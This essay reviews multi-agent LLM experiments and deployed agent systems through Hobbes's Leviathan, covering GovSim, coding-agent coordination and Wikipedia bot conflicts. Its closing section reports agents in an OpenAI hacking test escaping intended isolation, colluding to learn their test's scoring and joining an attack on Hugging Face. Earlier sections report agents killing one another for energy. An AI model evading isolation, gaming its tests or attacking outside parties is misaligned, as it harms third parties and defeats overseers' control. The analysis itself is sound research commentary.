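In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language-model agents would leave a state of nature the way Hobbes described. Nine agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, each start with 10 units of land and 2 units of food, and eat 1 unit of food a day. Each day an agent may farm, offer a trade, give something away or try to rob another agent. Farming yields a random amount of food between zero and the number of units of land the agent holds.

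The victim of a robbery can resist or concede. If it resists, the stronger side is somewhat more likely to win. If it concedes, it permanently becomes the robber's subordinate and must let the robber take any of its land or food. In return, the robber is supposed to protect it from outsiders. A superior that concedes to another agent brings all its subordinates with it. Dai and colleagues call these agreements social contracts, and say that a commonwealth exists once every agent answers to one sovereign.

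They measure conflict as attempted robberies divided by the total of robberies, trade offers and farming actions. In the one run they describe day by day, robberies made up more than 60 per cent of actions at first, and a single sovereign emerged on day 21. All four runs with the standard settings ended with one sovereign. The table gives averages over 85 runs, including some with altered settings.

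| Share of all actions | Before there is one sovereign | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

For nine agents that each act once a day, this is a drop from about 3.5 robberies a day to one every three days. The rise in farming also fits Hobbes's view that most of the damage of war came from work left undone.

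### What the design settled in advance

The rules make a single sovereign almost certain. Contracts never end, and a group that joins another brings all its members, so the number of independent agents can only fall. Nine independent agents become one commonwealth once eight of them have conceded, whatever their reasons. The experiment can therefore show how long this takes, but not whether a commonwealth would form or last if subordinates could leave it. Hobbes also distinguished a commonwealth that people set up by agreement from one that a conqueror acquires by force. These agents could only form the second kind, which is easier to explain because it doesn't require trust.

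The rules also explain part of the fall in violence, because subordinates may not attack or resist their superior. But subordinates could still rob one another, and they must sometimes have done so, because about a quarter of the robberies under a sovereign met resistance. They seem to have robbed one another much less than they could have, which the rules don't explain.

Scarcity is a poor explanation for the early violence, because all nine agents could have lived comfortably by farming. An agent that farms 10 units of land gets an average of 5 units of food a day and needs only 1. Its harvest falls below 1 unit on one day in ten.

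The prompts explain more of the agents' behaviour. Dai and colleagues gave each agent Hobbes's three causes of quarrel by telling it that it was self-centred and covetous, that it was suspicious of others because it knew little about them, and that glory mattered more to it than self-preservation. They also told it that no ethical considerations restrained it. The prompts contain the word "commonwealth", and GPT-3.5 had very probably learned about *Leviathan* in training, so it may have been continuing the book's story. Dai and colleagues make the fairly careful claim that they have shown a "structurally Hobbesian dynamic", and say that their agents don't reproduce the psychology of the people Hobbes described.

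Dai and colleagues also varied the agents' memory, which normally holds the last 30 events that involved them. With a memory of one day, agents took more than 90 days on average to settle on a sovereign, though Dai and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that such groups never did. Groups with longer memories tended to agree sooner, but memory accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between runs. When agents lost their memories on becoming a superior or a subordinate, agreement took 36 days instead of 21. Dai and colleagues conclude that agents learn from defeat that submitting is to their advantage. But they advise agents in the prompt to concede only after losing many times to the same robber, and an agent that remembers only one day can't know that it has.

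Aggressiveness and covetousness made little difference, which Dai and colleagues take as a sign that language models respond weakly to single words in a prompt. The cause may instead be the scales used for these traits. In the prompt, covetousness ranges from 1.1 to 1.6, but the program draws it from a normal distribution with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 5. If those settings are right, about 96 per cent of the agents had a value outside the range given in their prompt.

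The most revealing variation changed top-p, a setting that restricts a model to its more probable words. At a top-p of 0.5, the agents did nothing but rob and resist, and lower values generally delayed or prevented the rise of a sovereign. GPT-3.5's most probable response to these prompts was evidently to fight, and the agents got out of the war partly because they sometimes gave a less probable response.

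### Killing for the last ration

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, left such motives out. Their prompt describes a grid where agents use energy at every step, die when it runs out, and can share energy or kill a neighbour to take what it has. In the harshest test, two agents stand side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the grid contains no other energy. An agent that stays still uses 1 unit per step, so it can last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it kills the other at once. A second version of the prompt adds a sentence describing the agent as a player in a simulation game.

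| Model | Trials with an attack | The same, as a "game" | Trials with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The last column refers to the version without the extra sentence. Two smaller OpenAI models never attacked either. In many trials the agents searched for energy together until both died.

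Every percentage is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model and version. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had no effect. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked out of a genuine survival instinct, which weakened once the model took the situation for a game. The sentence may equally have given the model a different role to play. Neither account explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often in both versions.

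An attacker here gains the victim's energy, so the attacks look mostly like what Hobbes called competition. Fear may contribute, since a kill is final and the neighbour could strike first. Before it attacked, one agent mentioned that the other hadn't answered its message. The experiment can't separate the two motives, but it could if the victim's energy vanished at its death. An agent would then have nothing to gain by killing except safety, much as in the button game that Simunovic and colleagues ran with people.

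### Emptying the lake

Agents can also ruin one another without any means of attack. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, where five copies of one language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit, but if fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the population never recovers. If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every time and each agent has caught 120 tonnes after a year. Two other settings, a pasture and a river that factories pollute, follow the same rules.

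Each model had five runs in each setting. GPT-4o sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of its runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent, Qwen-110B in 20 per cent and GPT-4 in 7 per cent. The eight other models in the main comparison did not do so in any run. Several of them used up the resource in the first month, so each agent collected about 20 tonnes, a sixth of what it would have collected by showing restraint.

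Temptation alone doesn't explain such a quick collapse. Catching an extra tonne pays in the short run, as it did on the lake with ten boats, but an agent that expected the others to hold back would do far better over the year by leaving most of the fish. It has reason to take everything at once only if it expects the others to do the same. Agents may therefore exhaust the stock out of suspicion, in which case reassurance would change their behaviour, or simply because they fail to think ahead.

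Piatti and colleagues found some evidence for the failure to think ahead. When they asked models to choose a catch with no group to consider, even the best model chose a sustainable one at most 30 per cent of the time. Removing the monthly discussion raised overuse by 22 per cent in the four models that had a survival rate above 10 per cent. In most conversations, the agents agreed on catches at or below the sustainable limit. Excuses and punishments together made up only about 1 per cent of what they wrote, so they reached and kept these agreements almost without the enforcement that Hobbes thought necessary. The experiment doesn't show whether discussion reassured the agents or simply let one that had worked out the sustainable catch tell the others.

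The same doubt applies to the best-known result. Moral philosophers sometimes test an action by asking "What if everybody does that?" Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource then lasted four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units. But the warning included the amount, which most of the models had failed to calculate themselves, so the gain may owe little to moral reasoning. Testing a version that asked the question without giving the amount would settle this.

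Agreements among these agents were also fragile. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then added a fifth that was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches, but in others the fish stock collapsed.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the work and found that large models could sustain the lake with or without the added sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. They ran only the fishery, the setting in which GovSim's agents had done best, and only three times per model and version. They also put the stronger DeepSeek-V3 and the weaker GPT-4o-mini in one group, and found that the stronger agents could lead the weaker ones to behave similarly. That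 is mildly encouraging for systems with many owners, although none of these agents had orders to exploit the others.

### Agents that write their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave newer models a harder version of GovSim. Each of five agents needs 7 units of fish a round and starves if its catch and savings don't cover that. An agent can also propose a law by writing it as a short program, which a checker tests on a copy of the world before all five agents vote on it. Unlike any real sovereign, the program then enforces the law in every later round without making errors or using resources.

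The lake comes in three versions. An ample lake can yield 50 units every round, and the group needs 35. A tight lake shrinks over time, so that total supply just equals total need over the whole game. A failing lake shrinks until it yields 28 units a round, enough for four agents. Rehm ran each version 40 times, five times with each of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. A group succeeds if it lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves, though it may exile members.

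| Lake | Nobody starves, no laws | Nobody starves, with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Failing | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement on the ample lake was nine more successful runs out of 40. That would be statistically significant on its own, but not after Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons. On the failing lake, laws made no clear difference. An average of 0.45 agents survived, with or without laws, although the lake could have fed four. The groups therefore lost far more agents to overfishing than to the shortage itself.

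Exiling one member early would have solved the problem, and the agents often proposed exile. Proposals whose preview named an agent to exile made up 17 per cent of all proposals but passed only 1.6 per cent of the time, whereas catch limits passed 35 per cent of the time. On the failing lake, agents facing removal voted for the proposal 6 per cent of the time, which fits Hobbes's view that nobody can give up the right to defend his own life. More surprisingly, the agents that would have stayed voted yes only 18 per cent of the time. Perhaps the models were reluctant to harm others, but many of the proposals were also bad, since 91 of 118 would have removed two or more members when removing one was enough.

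Rehm tested a sovereign by letting one agent enact laws without a vote. The success rate on the failing lake rose from 2.5 to 15 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance. These rulers also passed slightly fewer laws than the voters did, so the test doesn't show what a more active ruler would achieve. A common reserve of 100 units raised the rate to 27.5 per cent. The reserve could cover a shortfall of 7 units for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. With it, proposals for exile almost disappeared, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Most groups still failed, because the agents had to pass a law to share out the reserve.

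The agents' willingness to remove someone depended heavily on how the choice was presented. Rehm varied only when one law would take effect. When the preview named an agent who would be removed at once, 8 per cent of voters approved the law. When the removal would come later and the preview showed no victim, 55 per cent approved, though most of them mentioned the removal in their reasons. In another test on the failing lake, agents accepted their own exile 34 per cent of the time. Adding a sentence about duty to the community raised this to 91 per cent, and adding one about self-interest cut it to 2.5 per cent. Because presentation changed the results this much, a single trial is weak evidence of how self-interested a model is in general.

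### Five agents and five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. Five copies of a model sit around a table, with forks in place of chopsticks. At each of up to 30 steps, an agent may grab the left fork, grab the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. A run counts as a deadlock if the agents hold all the forks and none has two, or if time runs out before every agent has eaten enough. For comparison, the benchmark includes agents that choose at random.

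| Agent | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they act in turn | Meals per step when all act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random choice | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |

When all the agents acted at once, every language model deadlocked more often than agents choosing at random. For GPT-5.2 the gap is small and could be chance, since each figure rests on only 20 or 30 runs. Copies of one model often all reach for the same side, which random agents rarely do. But three of the models ate more than the random agents, so the deadlock rate alone is misleading. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026) describes a scoring rule with the same weakness, under which a group that never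 eats can still earn 1.0 if it avoids deadlock and a penalty for idling.

Acting in turn should remove the difficulty, because each agent sees what the previous one did. It did for three of the models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in some runs. It spent about 36 per cent of its actions waiting, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini. In the failed runs, its agents waited or tried to take forks that weren't available, and none of them put a fork down. Grok 4.1 had a milder form of the same problem.

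Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one thing at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often.

| Change | Deadlock when all act at once |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% |
| Advice to consider what the others will do | 5% |
| Advice to wait a step or two at random | 0% |
| A rule that odd seats grab left first and even seats grab right first | 0% |
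| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% |

With only one round of messages, five similar agents announce their plans at the same time and may well announce the same plan. In later rounds, they can adjust to what they have read. The agents did what they had announced 76 per cent of the time. A memory of earlier steps made no detectable difference.

The seat rule breaks the tie between identical agents. With five philosophers, it produced 0.73 meals per step, the most of any remedy, compared with 0.56 for three rounds of messages and 0.28 for random waiting. It needs no extra messages, whereas the three rounds required four or five times as many calls to the model.

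This trial gives the clearest evidence of collision of any described here. The agents blocked one another even though none gained from another's hunger or had reason to fear an attack. A rule about which agent goes first stopped the blocking, and the agents had no motive to break it. Rival firms' agents might have a motive if an agent could eat more by ignoring its seat number.

### Whether more capable models interfere less

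Piatti and colleagues tested models in GovSim, a simulation in which agents fish from a shared lake, and separately tested the skills that the simulation requires. A model's score at choosing a sustainable catch on its own accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long its groups survived. This doesn't prove that the skill caused the survival, because a model that is good at one task tends to be good at others. But it is consistent with groups failing because agents didn't realise that their catch would empty the lake.

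Newer models may have improved further. Without any laws, Rehm's groups kept the ample lake going, with at least one agent alive, in 72.5 per cent of runs, compared with 53 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Rehm's agents knew they needed 7 units, which gave them a modest target, and GPT-4o's figure includes the pasture and the river, which models found harder than the lake.

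Success on the failing lake also rose, from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, when Rehm let agents reason at length before they proposed laws and made decisions. These agents passed nearly three times as many laws, and all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership. Rehm points out that this conflicts with reports that stronger reasoners cooperate less. In one of these, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where players can benefit from a shared good without contributing to it.

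The results may be compatible. In a public goods game, each agent decides only its own contribution, and one that reasons carefully sees that it can keep its money. When agents vote on a law, each is deciding for the whole group, so a careful reasoner concludes that everyone needs a limit. The frontier models in *OpenSocialJax*, which left the river for others to clean, also chose only for themselves. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but an experimenter could give the same reasoning models the same lake with and without binding laws.

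Violence shows no clear trend with model size in Masumori and Ikegami's results, although they write that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in the version without the game sentence. The company that trained a model seems to matter more than its size, but six trials per model are too few to establish this.

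Greater ability doesn't reliably prevent collisions. Hasan and BusiReddyGari overstate their case when they conclude that deadlocks depend on the protocol around a model and not on the model's capability. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had very different deadlock rates under the same protocol, too different to be chance. But the ranking of the models doesn't follow their general ability. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in most runs even when its agents took turns, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and agents choosing at random had no deadlocks in that version.

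## Observations of deployed software agents and vehicles

Wikipedia has one of the longest public records of programs working in a shared environment. Volunteers write programs called bots to do repetitive chores, such as correcting spelling, undoing vandalism and repairing links, and anyone can look up the edits a bot has made. Nobody told these bots to be suspicious or made them compete for a scarce resource, so their record is a useful check on the experiments.

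### How often Wikipedia's bots fight

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) studies reverts on 13 language editions of Wikipedia over the site's first ten years. A revert restores an earlier version of a page, undoing someone's work. On the English edition, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, while each human editor reverted other people about 3 times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's work for years.

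Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that the two averages are misleading on their own, because bots make far more edits than people do. On the English edition, 0.2 per cent of bots' edits reverted other bots and 7.9 per cent of people's edits reverted other people, so people reverted one another about 40 times as often per edit. Reciprocal reverts were a stronger sign of conflict between bots. In 46 per cent of the pairs in which one bot had reverted another, the second had also reverted the first, compared with 9 per cent of such pairs among people.

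Most of these reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that the editions had slightly different naming rules and that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate.

Geiger and Halfaker replied in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2017) that most of the supposed fights were routine maintenance. They collected 561,936 cases in which one bot reverted another on an article, from seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They sorted the cases by the notes that bots leave with their edits and checked random samples by hand. Link maintenance accounted for 95.8 per cent of the cases. Half of all the reverts undid an edit more than two months old, a long delay for a fight. They concluded that at most 4 per cent of the reverts, and most likely about 0.5 per cent, were real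 conflicts over what an article should contain.

One example shows how maintenance can look like a fight. Wikipedia uses redirects, which are pages that forward readers from an alternative title to the right article. In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations", and a program called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the same redirect. This restored the exact text the redirect had before Xqbot's edit, so DarknessBot's edit counts as a revert. But the two bots were running the same code and doing the same job, and any disagreement was between the two human editors.

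The largest apparent attack was also harmless. In March 2013, Addbot removed 146,614 links that other bots had added to Wikipedia, all within 20 days. A new central database had made the links redundant, and Wikipedia's editors had approved their removal in advance.

The two papers also seem to disagree about how often bots hit back, but they measured different things.

| English Wikipedia | What counts as hitting back | How common it was |
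|---|---|---|
| Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2001–2010 | The second bot reverts the first on any article | 46% of pairs |
| Geiger and Halfaker, 2001–2016 | The second bot reverts the first on the same article | 7% of reverts |

Suppose bot A updates a link that bot B had set on ten articles, and B does the same to A's links on ten other articles. The first measure counts these edits as reciprocal reverts, but the second doesn't, because no article changed back and forth. Two busy bots with the same job will eventually undo each other's edits somewhere, so the second measure is better evidence of conflict.

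### The real bot fights

Some of the fights were real, such as the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot. Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form. FrescoBot, whose job was to shorten such links, did so every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012, when somebody noticed and Mathbot's owner changed the program.

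The most intense fight in the data took place in July 2016. The two bots' owners agreed completely about what the bots should do, but CyberBot II had a bug. It was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, and instead it deleted part of the reference. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II deleted the text again. They made 41 reverts on one article in four days, and 396 in total across 15 pages.

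The bots weren't acting out of fear, since they had no estimate of what other bots intended. Taking turns can't prevent this kind of collision. Mathbot and FrescoBot were already taking turns, and they needed a rule about which form of link to keep. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) gives a similar explanation. Bots move through articles almost at random, so the number of clashes depends on how often two bots with conflicting instructions meet. Once they meet, the clash can continue indefinitely because each keeps following its instructions.

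Geiger and Halfaker seem to be right in this dispute. Reverts between bots made up at most 1 per cent of bots' edits to articles, so even if 4 per cent of those reverts were hostile, fights accounted for no more than one edit in 2,500. Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs Wikipedia and both were long-standing contributors, but they published their data and code so that others could check the result. Tsvetkova and colleagues had themselves described the disagreements as a small proportion of bots' activity.

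The dispute shows that edit logs can easily mislead. A log records that a page returned to an earlier state, but not why. The notes that bots leave are some help, but they describe what the programmer meant the bot to do. While CyberBot II was deleting references, its notes described the edits as rescuing them. Geiger and Halfaker had to read discussion pages and approval requests, and talk to Wikipedians, to find out what had happened. Logs can also hide conflict. An agent that left a page alone because it expected another to overwrite its work would appear in neither count, although Hobbes thought that abandoned work was most of the harm of war.

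The low rate of fighting between bots doesn't show what kept it low. The English Wikipedia has had a committee that approves bots since 2004, and any administrator can block a bot that misbehaves. Geiger and Halfaker found no conflict that Wikipedians hadn't already noticed and settled, and they credit this system. They may well be right, but there is no Wikipedia without such a committee to compare it with. Reverts between bots on English articles later fell from 99,694 in 2013 to 13,245 in 2016, but this isn't good evidence for the committee, because the fall was largely due to the new database taking over the links.

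### Twenty programmers and one lock

Unlike Wikipedia's bots, agents built on language models can notice that another agent is in their way. In early 2026, two companies published accounts of what happened when many such agents wrote software together. Both companies sell coding agents, and all the figures are their own.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published by Lin in January, describes experiments at Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. At first all the agents had equal status. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice. A lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time, but agents held it too long, forgot to release it, failed while holding it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents did the work of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving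 codebases*, puts the output at one to three agents' worth.

A lock can cause this much delay even when no agent suspects another. Suppose an agent working alone needs ten minutes for a task, so it completes six an hour, and holds the lock for four of those minutes. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so all the agents together can complete at most 15 tasks an hour, as many as two and a half agents would complete working alone. Once the lock is in constant use, adding agents lengthens the queue without increasing the number of tasks completed.

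Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an edit only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin writes that they avoided contention and conflict, and no agent took responsibility for the project as a whole.

This is the closest either company's account comes to Hobbes's diffidence, in which farmers plant nothing because they can't count on keeping the crop. But the agents may have been cautious because their instructions were vague, not because of one another. Lin found that an agent told to "generate many tasks" usually produced only a few, and that asking for 20 to 100 made it much more ambitious. Cursor could have separated the two explanations by giving a lone agent the same choice of tasks and seeing whether it picked harder ones.

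### Planners and workers

Cursor's next design separated planners, which divided up the project, from workers, which each completed one task. After several revisions, planners could appoint sub-planners for parts of the project, and workers edited their own copies of the code without talking to one another. Lin reports that hundreds of agents could then work on one project with few conflicts. During a week of building a web browser, the agents saved, at their peak, about 1,000 changes an hour. That rate measures activity more than quality, since Cursor expected imperfect code and never meant outsiders to use the browser.

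The planner prevented collisions by giving agents separate tasks, much as a social law does. Unlike Hobbes's sovereign, it punished nobody, and in the final design it had no information about which worker had taken a task.

Central control and strict rules also caused problems. Cursor had added an "integrator" to check and combine all the agents' work, but removed it because hundreds of agents were waiting for it. When Cursor required every change to be free of errors, one small mistake could stop the whole project, as many agents left their own tasks to fix it and interfered with one another's repairs. Cursor got more done by allowing small errors to remain temporarily.

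These before-and-after comparisons suggest that separate roles helped, but Cursor changed several things at once. It also rewrote the agents' instructions repeatedly, and Lin thinks instructions matter more than either the model or the software around it. He reports no run in which equal agents had the later instructions, so the separate roles may explain only part of the improvement.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

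In February, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described a project at Anthropic that had no planner. Sixteen copies of Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Each agent chose its own task and claimed it by placing a small file in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the second had to pick another. These agents got in one another's way only if they wanted the same task, unlike Cursor's agents, which had all needed the same lock.

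The arrangement worked while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux operating system was one giant task. All sixteen agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files in Linux and gave the new compiler the rest, chosen at random. If the result failed, the fault was probably in the files the new compiler had handled. The agents then found different bugs in different files, so all sixteen could make progress again.

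This was a collision, since the agents had a common goal and nothing to fear from one another. The case is also a slightly better comparison than Cursor's, because Carlini changed how the work was divided without appointing a planner. Equal status therefore didn't cause the failure by itself. The compiler cost nearly $20,000 to produce and is 100,000 lines long. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) cites a generally favourable review of the code by Chris Lattner, a compiler expert, but a review of finished code can't show how often the agents obstructed one another while writing it.

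Within each company, the agents all had the same owner, and none had anything to gain at another's expense. The companies' records show how such agents interfere with one another, but not what they would do if one could profit from deleting another's work.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis compete for road space, so they are the closest real counterpart to the two robots at the crossing. In the summer of 2024, San Francisco residents complained that Waymo's cars were honking at one another through the night in a car park. Waymo said it had programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, to prevent low-speed collisions. In the crowded car park, the cars kept setting off one another's horns, and Waymo changed the software.

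The honking was a side effect of near-collisions, though it sounded like a quarrel. A horn is useful for alerting an inattentive human driver but does little good between two cars that have already detected each other. Counting honks as acts of aggression would be the same mistake as counting every revert on Wikipedia as a fight.

Self-driving cars can also block a road together without any fear or dispute over who goes first. In June 2022, a group of cars run by Waymo's rival Cruise stopped at a San Francisco junction and blocked it for about two hours, until employees moved them. The cars had reportedly lost contact with the company's servers. Stopping may be safe for one car, but many cars that share a fault and respond in the same way can close a street.

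A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 caused a different kind of jam. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send requests for staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. If 30 requests arrived each minute and staff could answer ten, 600 cars would be waiting after half an hour, and the last would wait an hour for its answer.

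This resembles the overfished lake more than the crossing, because each request took a little of the staff's time and delayed every other car. But Waymo, like a single owner of the lake, had good reason to reduce the requests, and it said afterwards that it would make its cars more decisive during power cuts.

These incidents became known because they were noisy or blocked traffic. Uneventful encounters between robotaxis go unreported, so these cases can't show how often robotaxis obstruct one another or whether human drivers would have done better. The cars in each case also belonged to a single company, so the cases provide no evidence about whether rival fleets would give way to each other.

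### Cooperation without a sovereign

An incident in July 2026 shows that agents with no authority over one another can cooperate on a large scale. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

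The agents asked one another for help, shared discoveries and divided up the work. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others passed parts of their assignments on. They also developed signals such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with one another when using shared equipment. These signals resemble the rules that Ostrom's fishers made for themselves. They didn't always work, and Wijk and colleagues write that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

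Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Duclaux and colleagues note that this seems irrational for the individual agent. The sacrifice may have been small, though, because many agents had impossible tasks and others had little time left. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance of passing and can give it up to raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. On average, the others gain one pass and the agent loses 0.02 of a pass. A purely selfish agent still wouldn't do this, but a slight concern for the others would be enough, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers".

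The situation also made cooperation unusually easy. Many agents had the same goal, a passing score on a task they couldn't complete honestly. One agent's pass didn't prevent another's, so a useful discovery could help them all. Most of the agents were also near-copies. Greenblatt (2026), in a separate summary under the same title, reports that a single internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The agents might have behaved quite differently if only the ten best could pass. There is no such group to compare them with, so it isn't clear whether the shared goal, the similarity between agents or a trained habit of helpfulness mattered most.

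The participation rate also needs careful interpretation. Of the 533 agents that were already exchanging messages when the attack took off, over 90 per cent soon joined it. But the investigators' data covered only agents that had taken part in the exchange, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. The investigators also had just six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records.

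The agents mainly wanted information about how their test was scored, and they joined in the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. Neither fear nor collision explains their behaviour, since Hugging Face hadn't threatened them and wasn't competing with them for anything. The harm came from cooperation, as it does when companies collude at their customers' expense, so peace among agents doesn't guarantee safety for anyone else.

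The alliance would not have surprised Hobbes, who expected the weak to band together against the strong. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan*, he argues that people may unite against a common enemy without a sovereign, but will fall out once the enemy is gone and their interests diverge. The July incident can't be used to test that claim, because the investigation covers less than a week of the agents' cooperation. Many of the agents also stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.
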